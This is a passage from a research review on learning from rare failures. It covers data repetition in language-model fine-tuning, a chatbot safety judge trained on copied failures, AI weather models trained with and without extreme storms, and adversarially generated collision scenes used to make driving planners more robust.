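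The fleet's developer would be copying a small part of a large training set. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, keeping repeated documents at 10% of the training text and varying how often each one appeared. The model's general loss was worst at an intermediate number of repeats, so a moderate pool of documents repeated many times could do more harm than a tiny pool repeated even more often or a large pool repeated a few times. At the largest scale they tested, the worst setting wasted about a third of the computation. If the developer copied each of the 20 collisions 1,000 times, the copies would make up about 9% of the fleet's training set. Because this pool is tiny and repeated so often, the general damage might be well below the worst case. The experiment does not measure how much the model would learn from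 the copies.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on 5,000 examples from each of four business tasks. Held-out loss reached its lowest point by about the second pass through the data and then rose in every case, although an automated judge rated the models' work as good or better after eight passes. General instruction-following got worse in about half the cases. In one, the score on IFEval, a test of instruction-following, fell from 0.73 after two passes to 0.34 after eight.

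Eight passes also mean four times as many updates as two, so this decline may be due to longer training rather than repetition. In 12 separate comparisons that held the number of examples shown constant, replacing repeats of 5,000 examples with 10,000 different ones lowered the held-out loss every time, by 16% on average.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. Judged by held-out loss, training of the business models should have stopped after two passes, and Kopiczko and colleagues' reasoning models were overfitting too. But both kept their gains in answer quality for much longer.

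That does not explain why Kotha and Liang's models tolerated 64 repetitions, since Kotha and Liang also measured loss. Model size doesn't seem to explain it either. Their models were about 50 times smaller than the main business models, but O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge found that a smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, overfitted more than the ones with 8 billion. The type and amount of text probably matter as well.

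The studies also tested different general abilities. Kopiczko and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found that many passes over 200 examples did less damage than one pass over a larger set with the same number of updates. IFEval tests whether a model can write a response that follows instructions. A model could keep its knowledge while losing some of its ability to follow instructions, so the two findings are compatible. Neither test would detect the fragility Sheikh found, which appeared only after another round of training.

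### Repeating a text or rewriting it

Language models can also learn from the same information in different words. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, compared this with exact repetition, using 36 research papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were new to the models. Some models saw each document repeated word for word, and others saw it along with nine paraphrases. A third group saw the same content rewritten as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and questions and answers. All the models saw the same total amount of text about the documents.

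At a small batch size, a seven-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 repetitions of the original and then got sharply worse. With paraphrases, it kept improving for about 40. Larger batches, which mixed in more unrelated text, also prevented the decline, and paraphrasing then had little advantage over repeating the original.

Rewriting in new forms helped even with large batches. On multiple-choice questions that required combining facts, the model scored 42.1% after repetition, 41.7% with paraphrases and 50.9% with the new forms alone. The new forms also improved recall of stated facts, to 42.3% from 37.2% with repetition, although the rewritten texts contained the tested phrases less often. The rewriting did not require a strong model, but the benefit depended on the size of the model being trained, and models with one billion parameters gained little.

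In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could use what it had learned. They taught Qwen3-4B invented facts, for instance that a certain metal melts when cooled below −10 °C, and then asked it whether a container made of that metal could hold liquid nitrogen. They trained some versions of the model on the same statement in two formats, and others for the same number of steps on 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences.

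After repetition, models stated the relevant fact 26 to 28 percentage points more often than they answered the question correctly. Varied examples reduced this gap to 3 or 4 points. Increasing the repetition from 24 steps to 192 did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact.

The difference grew when the model learned 20 facts one after another. It could answer 1% of questions about the earlier facts if the researchers had taught every fact by repetition, and 46% if they had used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. Forgetting depended on how the model learned the later facts. If it learned them from repeated statements, it forgot an earlier fact even when it had learned that fact from varied examples.

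A developer who retrains a model after each new accident is in a similar position. Training repeatedly on the latest failure could make the model worse at handling the previous ones. However, repetition also changed the model's parameters more, which may account for part of the forgetting. Varied examples did harm too. After the model was taught 20 facts that way, its score on 100 general test items fell from 81.0% to 62.3%.

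### Which results apply to catastrophes

Nearly every question in these tests calls for the skill or fact being taught, so none of these experiments measured false alarms at a realistic base rate.

Repeating a few examples probably will not give a warning model the large advantage it gave reasoning models. That advantage came partly from learning to finish an answer, which the models learned as well from wrong solutions as from correct ones. A warning model needs correct labels, since a collision labelled as a safe drive would teach it to treat collisions as safe. The limits of 2, 20 and 64 repetitions do not apply directly either, because they depend on the model, the batch size and the measure.

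The advantage of varied examples is more likely to apply, because a model that has to prevent accidents must transfer what it learned to situations it has not seen. But the texts in these experiments varied in how they presented a known fact or problem. Describing a daytime pedestrian collision in 24 ways might help a model understand that collision without teaching it about children running out from behind vans.

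Sheikh's result also gives developers good reason to repeat the failure tests after every later round of training, and to keep some failure examples in the training data. No one has yet shown that failure detection learned through repetition is fragile in the same way as mathematics learned through repetition, but the effort of checking is small compared with the harm from a missed catastrophe.

### A safety judge trained on copied failures

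The judge that Keeman and Keeman trained in August 2026 gives a chatbot's reply six scores from 0 to 5. These include scores for the safety of its advice, how it handles a crisis, and boundaries, meaning whether the chatbot avoids making the user dependent on it. The judge also reports whether the user is in crisis. Of 3,000 replies, 652 counted as failures because at least one score should have been below a set limit. Of these failures, 92% involved advice or boundaries, and 69% involved only one or both of those.

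In one version, Keeman and Keeman showed the model every failure three times. The proportions among the failures stayed the same, but the share of training replies with a boundary failure rose from 17% to 36%, and the share with an advice failure from 6% to 13%. The model then became too indiscriminate in giving low scores for advice and boundaries. In the next version, they tripled only the rare failures that involved neither advice nor boundaries, and showed the others once.

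| Measure | Before fine-tuning | All failures tripled | Only rare kinds tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on advice | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.33 |
| Agreement on boundaries | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.735 |
| Agreement on the overall score | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Share of failures caught | 22% | 37% | 49% |

Agreement is measured against the target scores, and 1 is a perfect match. The last version was trained on fewer copied failures than the previous version but detected more failures.

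Scores that were only too harsh would also lower the agreement, but a developer could fix them by rescaling. Keeman and Keeman rescaled the scores from the version with all failures tripled. This closed only about 16% of the gap in overall agreement and caught no more failures, so the copies had damaged the ranking of replies as well as the scale. In the idealised case, uniform copying does not change the ranking. The results may differ because each reply carries six scores, so copying it because of bad advice also triples the weight of the other five. The model also made only one pass over the data, so the effect of the copies had little time to fade, as it can in networks that fit all their training examples.

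The final judge detected 92% of the crises, and it reported a crisis in 14% of replies when the correct share was 12%. It still missed 335 of the 652 failures. Of those, 270 involved boundaries and 34 involved the handling of a crisis.

These figures cover all 3,000 replies, including the ones the model trained on, so they may overstate how well it would grade new conversations. Both fine-tuned versions had that advantage, so the comparison between them is more reliable than either score alone. The target scores are a weighted blend of three commercial models' grades, with weights based on one psychologist's judgment. More than one reply in five counted as a failure, so even the rarer kinds of failure may be much more common than the catastrophes a developer most wants to prevent.

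## Weather models trained with and without extreme storms

Weather is a good test of coverage because researchers can delete a known kind of catastrophe from decades of records, retrain the same model and see what it can no longer forecast. AI weather models learn to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then repeat that prediction step to forecast days ahead. Many train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physics-based model.

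### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) ran this test on NVIDIA's FourCastNet model in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but missing from the record. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5, and stronger storms have lower air pressure at the centre. ERA5 understates their strength, so Sun and colleagues chose pressure thresholds to suit its data. Pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly indicates Category 3 or above, and pressure below 970 hPa indicates Category 5.

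They trained FourCastNet on five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015.

| Training data | What they removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | 25% of snapshots, none with a strong cyclone | About as good as with full data |
| No strong cyclones | The 25% of snapshots with a Category 3 to 5 cyclone anywhere | Far too weak |
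| None in the Western Pacific | Snapshots with a strong cyclone there | Partly successful there |
| None in the North Atlantic | Snapshots with a strong cyclone there | Partly successful there |

The researchers trained five models on each of the five versions of the data and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. Each model made 51 forecasts per storm from slightly different starting conditions, so each version of the data had 255 forecasts per storm.

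Hurricane Lee intensified rapidly in 2023. Almost all forecasts from models trained on the full data showed its pressure falling below 970 hPa, though about a day late. Every forecast from the models trained without strong cyclones showed Lee weakening at first, and none showed its pressure falling below 980 hPa within five days. The other storms followed the same pattern. Even when a forecast began after the storm's pressure had fallen below 988 hPa, these models weakened the storm towards the strengths in their training data. A few forecasts did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation was breaking down.

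The random removal shows that the smaller data set did not cause the failure. Standard scores would not have revealed the failure, because the models trained without strong cyclones did about as well as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the strongest cyclones.

The deleted snapshots made up a quarter of the data, so strong cyclones were far more common in the full set than collisions are in the fleet's data. The experiment measures what happens when a kind of event is absent, and provides little evidence about learning from two or three examples. Sun and colleagues also tested only one fairly old model, which they chose because it took little compute to train. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because those models learn in much the same way.

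### Learning from storms in another ocean

The data without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics, but these did not help. Tropical cyclones get their energy from the heat released by condensing water vapour, and their winds become much stronger as the pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature differences across the atmosphere, and can have low pressure but light winds.

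Training on tropical cyclones from another ocean did help. Models trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones still predicted that every Category 5 storm there would intensify. For 3 of the 13 storms, they did about as well as models trained on the full data. Western Pacific storms made up about half of the strong cyclones in the record, so the remaining gap may be due to fewer training examples. In a later article for SIAM News, a mathematics magazine, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues report that other models show similar transfer between regions for extreme rainfall.

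For the fleet, this suggests that recordings of pedestrian collisions in one city could help prevent similar ones in another. Even thousands of minor bumps in car parks might teach the model little about high-speed crashes.

### What copies and interpolated storms could add

Sun and colleagues did not train on copied or interpolated storms. Neither could have supplied the missing extreme storms, because every copy or interpolation of the remaining tropical cyclones would still have had a pressure of at least 988 hPa. Averaging the weather maps of two cyclones in different places produces two cyclones weaker than the originals.

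Giving extreme events extra weight in training can help when the data contain such events but the model still underestimates them, as the models trained on the full data did. *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator* (2026) describes a model that adds fine detail to coarse climate simulations. The model matched the frequencies of extreme values better after its developers changed how they sampled the training data and weighted the errors. They made other changes too, so it is unclear how much the weighting helped.

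Enforcing physical laws is another possible remedy. In a real tropical cyclone, the forces from pressure differences and from the Earth's rotation roughly balance the circling winds. Within about 200 km of the centre, FourCastNet's forecasts broke this balance whether or not the model had trained on strong cyclones. The models trained on the full data still forecast strong storms fairly well, so Sun and colleagues conclude that the missing examples mattered more than the missing physics.

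### A rainfall generator that had not seen Harvey

Tsao, Chaney and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (October 2026). Their model, StormGen, takes the first hours of a storm and generates possible continuations. They trained it on a decade of hourly rainfall data from southeast Texas. For one test, they withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, which flooded Houston in 2017.

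StormGen then generated 32 continuations for each withheld storm. For a typical storm, 34.4% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and peak, and this share did not fall systematically with storm severity. For Harvey, Tsao and colleagues gave the model a single hour of rain and generated 64 continuations. The median continuation produced 268 mm of rain over two Houston watersheds in the next 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data, and one in ten produced more than about 460 mm.

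StormGen had an advantage over FourCastNet because its users told it to produce an extreme storm, while FourCastNet had to predict whether a storm would intensify. The test shows that StormGen can generate plausible extremes on request, which is useful for making failure examples, but not that it can predict which storms will become extreme.

The generated storms also tend to be too long and too wet, so Tsao and colleagues say their frequencies need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate risk. They report that adding storms to a short record made it cover more of the floods in later years, but those storms were altered versions of recorded ones, not StormGen output.

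Some extremes may also be easier to extrapolate to than others. In *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather Extremes?*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026) trained two AI emulators, fast imitations of a slower simulator, on 100 years of output from PlaSim, a simple climate model. They compared the results with another 92,000 years of PlaSim output. The emulators produced heatwaves far rarer than one in 100 years, and these developed much as they did in PlaSim. The emulators could get the frequencies of these heatwaves wrong, partly because they did not track soil moisture. Correcting just the mean and spread of the temperatures made the frequencies more accurate than those from extreme value theory, the standard statistical method for extrapolating from the largest recorded values.

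### How well current models forecast cyclones

FourCastNet gave one forecast for each starting condition, whereas newer models produce a range of possible outcomes. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of these newer models (Google DeepMind's GenCast and FGN, and NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3) with ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on 178 tropical cyclones. All three AI models had trained on data that included strong cyclones, so the test measures how well they learned from such storms and does not repeat the removal experiment.

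The AI models predicted cyclones' paths better than the physics-based model. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that could be compared, FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual position than the physics-based forecasts did. But FGN and GenCast generally underestimated peak winds early in the forecast, while the physics-based model stayed closer to the reference. The spread of the AI forecasts was also poorly calibrated.

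The training data may be part of the problem. Developers first trained FGN and GenCast on ERA5, which understates cyclone winds, and then fine-tuned them on ECMWF data with stronger storms. The models still predicted storm strengths closer to those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove ERA5 caused the error. If it did, training on failure examples that understate severity could leave an error that later fine-tuning does not remove.

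Although the models produced storms that were too weak, they had learned much of the structure of a cyclone, including how wind and pressure vary together. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, close to the −0.88 in the ECMWF data.

Heat forecasts show a similar gap between average performance and performance on extremes. In *Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026), AI models beat physics-based ones on several standard measures 10 to 15 days ahead, but generally correctly forecast fewer episodes of extreme heat than ECMWF's model. Many of them produced overly smooth temperature maps that missed the peaks.

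### Turning Hurricane Fiona into another Sandy

If the record lacks a kind of storm, developers can search for one in a simulator. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They looked for small changes to the weather two days earlier that would have sent it west into the United States, like Hurricane Sandy in 2012.

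They used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a neural network. It is differentiable, which means that a program can calculate how a small change in any starting value would alter the forecast. The search repeats three steps:

1. Run the forecast for 48 hours.
2. Calculate a loss, which is smaller when the pressure near Sandy's landfall site is lower and the changes to the starting weather are smaller.
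3. Adjust the starting weather slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

After 1,000 repetitions, the altered Fiona turned towards the coast and its pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy. The same method turned four other Atlantic hurricanes into storms of 922 to 936 hPa near the same place. Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes to Fiona's starting temperatures, similar in average size to the changes they had found. None produced a storm remotely like the altered one.

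The result depends on how heavily the loss penalises changes to the starting weather. With a penalty ten times as large, the storm's pressure fell only to 950 hPa, and with no penalty it fell to 896 hPa. No setting is obviously correct. The altered starting weather included a mass of cold air at about the limit of what weather balloons have recorded there at that time of year.

The main weakness is the model's grid, which is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. The model put the unaltered Fiona at 985 to 990 hPa for most of the two days, when the real storm was at 930 to 935. The altered storm weakened only to 929 hPa in a finer version of NeuralGCM, but Hakim and Agrawal say it still needs testing in a high-resolution physical model. The search also gives no probability for the storm, so a developer who trained on it would have no importance weight to correct the model's estimate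 of the risk.

### Searching for heatwaves with an AI guide

Rare-event sampling can supply those weights. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) found extreme heatwaves in PlaSim using a form of splitting, which copies promising simulations and ends the others. Earlier versions of this method scored each simulation by its current temperature. That works for a hot season, but a hot day in early July is weak evidence of a heatwave in August.

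Lancelin and colleagues instead trained an AI emulator on 100 years of PlaSim data. They started 400 PlaSim simulations on 2 July and paused them at intervals so that the emulator could forecast the average temperature in the first week of August. They copied the simulations with the hottest forecasts and kept track of the probabilities.

Lancelin and colleagues checked the 400 simulations against 50,000 ordinary ones and found that they gave accurate frequencies for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years. Estimates from 400 ordinary simulations were accurate only up to about one in 50 years. Splitting by current temperature produced almost no heatwaves rarer than one in 100 years, wrongly suggesting that heatwaves had reached an upper limit.

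The method produced examples of once-in-10,000-year heatwaves more than 100 times as efficiently as ordinary simulation. It also improved the precision of the estimated probabilities by a factor of about 100 for the US Midwest. For France, the improvement peaked at a factor of 25 and fell to 10 for the rarest events, probably because of sampling error.

When Lancelin and colleagues used the emulator in place of PlaSim to simulate heatwaves, it got the frequencies wrong even for events that occur every few decades. It could still guide the search because it only had to rank the simulations, while PlaSim determined what happened in each one. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor worked for the same reason. The heatwaves found in the search are only as realistic as PlaSim, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well PlaSim matches the real climate.

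A developer can also search the emulator itself for extreme events by steering its sampling toward them. *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) does this with a climate emulator. Without steering, only 2 of 16 runs produced even one example of the most extreme heat the researchers were looking for. Steering avoids running a physical model, but any error in how the emulator represents heatwaves carries over into the examples.

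### Has anyone trained on these events?

Two reports from 2026 suggest that training on a few simulated extremes works, but neither gives measurements. Hassanzadeh's talk to the American Physical Society, *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, described retraining AI emulators on extremes from a physics-based model. According to the abstract, a few samples can be enough for accurate forecasts of gray swans. The abstract does not report how many storms the researchers tested or how much the forecasts improved.

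An announcement that Smart Cities Dive published in April put the number at "as few as five cases" and referred readers to the SIAM News article for a summary of the findings. That article, by Sun and colleagues, describes the 2025 removal experiment but doesn't mention a test with five added storms.

Other work by members of the same group still treats such training as a future step. Lancelin and colleagues propose using their heatwaves to train emulators, and Wikner and colleagues' slides, also from April 2026, list retraining on searched-for extremes under future work. Hakim and Agrawal suggest a similar experiment with their altered hurricanes. So no one seems to have published a measurement of how much training on searched-for extremes improves a weather model.

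The claim is plausible because FourCastNet could use what it learned from strong cyclones in one ocean to forecast those in another. However, it learned from many such storms, and a model fine-tuned on only five could easily overfit. In *Target Concept Tuning Improves Extreme Weather Forecasting*, Ren, Gu and colleagues (2026) say that existing fine-tuning methods tend either to neglect extreme events such as typhoons or to overfit them and make other forecasts worse. A convincing test would therefore measure false alarms and errors in forecasts of ordinary weather, as well as accuracy on new extreme storms.

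Researchers may also be able to improve forecasts of extremes without adding examples of them to the training data. In *Mechanism-Aware Ensemble Conditioning for Data-Limited Emulation of Extreme Events*, Thiel, Bello-Rivas and colleagues (2026) gave a model an extra input that shows when small disturbances are about to grow quickly, as they often do before an extreme event. On average, this model predicted the frequency and extent of extreme values better than a model trained without this input on 20 times as much data. They tested it on simplified simulations of a flowing fluid, which are much easier to predict than real weather.

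### Heatwave forecasts with corrected probabilities

The value of more simulated data is better documented for heatwaves, although that evidence comes from ordinary long simulations. In *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks*, Miloshevich, Cozian and colleagues (2023) trained networks on 8,000 years of simulated weather from the climate model PlaSim to estimate the probability of a 14-day heatwave in France. Their forecasts were better than forecasts based on the long-term average frequency up to 15 days ahead using air-pressure patterns, and much further ahead using soil moisture.

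Because heatwaves are rare, Miloshevich and colleagues discarded some of the ordinary cases from the training set, then corrected the predicted probabilities to account for the removal. Keeping one ordinary case in ten has the same effect on the odds as including every heatwave ten times, so the same correction applies. The team judged the networks by the accuracy of these probabilities, so predicting heatwaves more often would not by itself have improved the score.

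Networks trained on only 100 years of data did much worse and generally could not use pressure patterns from across the whole hemisphere. They made better forecasts when given data from only the North Atlantic and Europe, whereas networks trained on several thousand years did better with the whole hemisphere. Even then, forecasts based on hemispheric pressure patterns were still improving as more data was added.

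## Driving systems trained on replayed, scripted and searched collisions

Driving researchers have searched simulators for failures, trained models on them, and tested those models on new emergencies. Weather researchers are still only proposing this experiment. The model is usually a planner, the program that decides where the car goes next. End-to-end planners work directly from sensor data such as camera images. Unlike a warning model, a planner has to respond to danger as well as recognise it, so each failure example must come with a safe manoeuvre to imitate or a reward for finding one.

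In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for each moment of a recorded drive, but its proposals don't change the recording. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the proposed path, so each proposal affects the situations the planner faces next.

### Attacks that change as the driver learns

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *CAT*, compared four kinds of training traffic. They took 500 scenes that Waymo's cars had recorded, used 400 for training and kept 100 for testing. The simulated driver learned by trial and error, with a reward for progress and a penalty for collisions. The other vehicles behaved in one of four ways:

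- **Replay:** they repeated their recorded movements. This adds no failures, so it serves as a baseline and does not test copied collisions.
- **Scripted attacks:** fixed rules changed another car's path to cause a collision.
- **Fixed search:** before training, a program searched for paths that would hit the car on its recorded route.
- **Updated search:** during training, the program kept searching for paths that would hit the car as the current driver drove it.

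In the updated search, a traffic-forecasting model generates 32 possible paths for one other vehicle. The program multiplies each path's probability by its estimated chance of hitting the car, based on the driver's last five attempts at the scene, and picks the path with the highest result. This favors plausible attacks over contrived ones. A search takes about three seconds. An earlier method took two and a half minutes, which was too long to repeat throughout training.

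| Training traffic | Crashes in recorded traffic | Crashes under searched attacks | Route completed in recorded traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 19.9% | 43.3% | 72.9% |
| Scripted attacks | 15.6% | 30.3% | 62.4% |
| Fixed search | 17.2% | 37.0% | 68.9% |
| Updated search | 13.4% | 28.2% | 72.5% |

The updated search had an advantage in the test with searched attacks, because the same program generated those attacks. But it also led to the fewest crashes in recorded traffic, where it had no such advantage. The fixed search led to more crashes than the scripts, perhaps because it aimed at the recorded route, which the learning driver often didn't follow.

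### Searching for one planner's collisions

Zhang and colleagues' driver used simple simulated sensors. Searching for the failures of a camera-based planner takes much more computation, because every attempted attack needs a new video. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to search without rendering the attempts.

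They worked with two published planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, and tested them on NeuroNCAP. This closed-loop benchmark uses realistic images to put the car on a collision course with a stationary vehicle, an oncoming one or one approaching from the side. In about 96% of each planner's collisions, the planner had detected the other vehicle. Seyam and colleagues therefore left the parts that process images alone and retrained only the planning part, using this procedure:

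1. **Build a surrogate.** They copied the planning part and attached a small network that feeds it the positions of vehicles and lanes instead of images. A program can then calculate how a small change in another vehicle's movement would alter the planner's path.
2. **Search for attacks.** The program adjusts another vehicle's steering and acceleration until it meets the car's predicted path at the right moment. It must stay on the road, avoid other traffic and move as a real vehicle could. A quality-diversity search varies the timing and angle of the attacks, and the program keeps the closest one for each recorded scene.
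3. **Find an escape.** Another search looks for the path that keeps the car farthest from the attacker. If no path leaves at least 4 metres between them after a one-second reaction delay, the program rejects the attack as unavoidable. It rejected 15% of attacks.
4. **Render and train.** A generative model turns the remaining scenes into six-camera videos, and the planner learns to follow the escape paths.

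For 50 scenes, the search took about 30 GPU hours and the rendering took another 70. Rendering every attempt would have taken about 4,300 GPU hours.

In ordinary recorded scenes, the surrogate predicted only 57% of SparseDrive's collisions and 54% of DiffusionDrive's, so the search probably misses many possible attacks. When Seyam and colleagues ran the original planners on the rendered attacks, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. The other scenes were still useful for training because they showed an escape that left more room.

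### Fifty scenes from each method

Seyam and colleagues limited every method to 50 scenes and used the same video generator and training procedure for all of them. The table shows the percentage of NeuroNCAP runs that ended in a collision, averaged over three training runs for each retrained planner.

| Added training scenes | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| The car recovers after drifting off its path | 23.8% | 34.7% |
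| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Searched near misses, with no reaction from the car | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Searched attacks on this planner, with an escape | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The searched attacks roughly halved both planners' collision rates. Scripted scenes gave SparseDrive about two thirds of the same improvement but barely helped DiffusionDrive.

Part of the difference arises because the scripts contained no vehicles approaching from the side, one of the benchmark's three categories. On a five-point safety score, SparseDrive did slightly better against oncoming vehicles after training on scripted scenes than on searched ones (4.13 versus 4.01), but much worse against vehicles from the side (4.14 versus 4.91). A developer who had thought of side collisions could have scripted some. However, DiffusionDrive scored higher with searched scenes in all three categories.

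The escape paths also affected the collision rate. The scripted scenes came with escape manoeuvres from a different program. When Seyam and colleagues replaced these with escapes from their own search, DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell from 34.3% to 30.8%. Better escapes therefore account for 3.5 of the 15.1 percentage points between scripted and searched scenes. Using maximum braking as the escape in every scripted scene gave a rate of 33.1%.

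Seyam and colleagues included each of the 50 scenes eight times, so these scenes made up about 13.6% of the training examples. Over 30 passes, the planner trained on each scene about 240 times. They repeated the other methods' scenes in the same way, so repetition does not explain the differences between methods. But the experiment does not show how well searched scenes would work without repetition.

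The planners probably did not just memorise the videos. The training and test scenes came from different recordings, and the benchmark creates its images with a different technique.

### Scenes searched against another planner

Seyam and colleagues also trained each planner on the scenes found by attacking the other one. SparseDrive's collision rate fell to 15.7%, a drop of 12.3 percentage points, compared with 15.8 when it trained on scenes found by attacking SparseDrive itself. DiffusionDrive's rate fell only to 30.8%, a drop of 6.7 points, compared with 18.3 from its own scenes. DiffusionDrive did no better with SparseDrive's scenes than with scripted scenes and the improved escapes, which also brought its rate to 30.8%.

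The two searches found different weaknesses. Most attacks on DiffusionDrive were vehicles cutting in, while those on SparseDrive also included oncoming vehicles and vehicles braking in front. This fits the earlier point that errors, unlike rare events, are specific to one model. With only two planners, it is hard to say how often a new search would be worth running.

### Attacks that no driver could escape

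A search that only maximises collisions may produce situations where the car crashes whatever it does. A driver that learns from rewards then gets the same penalty for braking, swerving and carrying on, so it doesn't learn which response is best. It can still learn to avoid such situations by driving slowly or hardly moving.

Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, tested whether removing unsolvable attacks helps. They started with the CAT method and checked each attack with an expert program that knows how every other vehicle will move. An attack counts as solvable if the expert avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. They then fine-tuned the attack generator to prefer solvable attacks, which reduced the unsolvable share from about 4% to 0.1%. The attacks still came about as close to a collision as before.

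When the driver was trained only on solvable attacks, its crash rate fell from 16.0% to 14.8% in recorded traffic and from 35.8% to 33.3% under attack. It also completed about two percentage points more of its routes in both tests. Crash rates varied between training runs by 1.3 to 2.6 points, so chance could explain much of the improvement. Any effect would also likely be small, because only 4% of the attacks were removed.

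The gain was larger when Mei and colleagues also chose scenarios to suit the driver's current ability. A separate model predicted the driver's chance of success in each scenario, and the program picked scenarios in proportion to the predicted chance of failure. Crash rates fell to 11.8% in recorded traffic and 31.4% under attack. Such a program needs to check that each scenario is solvable, because it would otherwise pick impossible ones most often, since the driver always fails them.

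This check counts too many collisions as avoidable because the expert knows what is coming. A program that knows a child is about to run out from behind a van can slow down in advance, but a real driver may have no reason to. Christiano's oracle would not count a collision as a failure if nobody could have foreseen it. Seyam and colleagues' one-second reaction delay comes closer to that standard.

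### Overfitting to the scenario generator

A driving system can do well on new scenes even if it has learned only how one program attacks. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation Through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (Nie, Mei and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by testing driving systems against attacks from programs they had not trained with. It also introduced a generator, SAGE, which blends the parameters of an aggressive model and a realistic one. SAGE's attacks become more aggressive and more frequent as training goes on.

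| Training traffic | Collisions under CAT's attacks | Collisions under scripted attacks | Average speed compared with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 45.4% | 46.1% | – |
| Scripted attacks | 34.8% | 29.3% | 32% slower |
| CAT | 29.8% | 38.9% | 22% slower |
| SAGE | 30.7% | 33.4% | 2% faster |

The driver trained on replayed traffic crashed about equally often under scripted attacks and CAT's attacks, which suggests that the two tests were similarly hard. The driver trained with CAT had a crash rate 9 points higher under scripted attacks than under CAT's, while the driver trained on scripts crashed more often under CAT's attacks. Both still did better than the replay-trained driver on the type of attack they hadn't trained on, so some of what they had learned transferred.

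The SAGE-trained driver came second in both tests and completed more of its routes than any other driver. Nie and colleagues attribute this to the range of attacks used in its training. The collision rates varied by 3 to 5 points, so its results are not clearly different from the best in either test. The speeds come from a test with SAGE's own attacks, which may have favoured this driver.

### Why open-loop tests mislead

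Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) found in *CriticalScenes* that the same failure examples can help one planner much more than another. They built editable 3D models of ordinary recorded scenes and moved one vehicle onto a collision course with the car's recorded route. A path-finding program then worked out how the car could swerve or brake in time. Unlike Seyam and colleagues' search, theirs did not target a particular planner.

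They fine-tuned SparseDrive and another planner, UniAD, on 100 of these scenes mixed with ordinary driving. The open-loop test measured error as the distance between the planned and reference positions three seconds ahead in 20 new emergencies. The closed-loop test was NeuroNCAP.

| Planner | Open-loop error | Closed-loop collisions |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD before | 16.77 m | 66.7% |
| UniAD after | 1.99 m | 65.2% |
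| SparseDrive before | 1.97 m | 52.7% |
| SparseDrive after | 2.39 m | 28.2% |

UniAD's error fell by almost 90%, but it crashed nearly as often as before. It hit fewer stationary vehicles but slightly more vehicles that were oncoming or coming from the side. SparseDrive's collision rate almost halved even though its error grew.

An open-loop test can underrate or overrate a planner. It gives a poor score to a planner that swerves safely where the reference path brakes. A good score is also possible for a planner that fails in closed-loop driving, where small departures from the reference add up and take the car into positions that the recording never contained. Seyam and colleagues found that training DiffusionDrive on searched near misses cut its open-loop collision rate from 1.67% to 0.63%, the lowest of any method, but did not reduce its closed-loop collisions.

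SparseDrive may have gained more because it chooses from a set of typical paths, and Theocharous and colleagues added nine evasive paths to the original 18. Adding these paths without further training raised the collision rate to 57.0%, so the planner needed to train on the examples to learn when to use the new paths. Nobody tested whether a similar change would help UniAD.

SparseDrive did best in closed-loop driving after two passes through the data and got worse with further training. Theocharous and colleagues reported the two-pass version, and if they chose it using the same benchmark, the 28.2% figure is somewhat optimistic. The original SparseDrive crashed in 52.7% of runs in their study and 28.0% in Seyam and colleagues', so the two studies' collision rates are not comparable.

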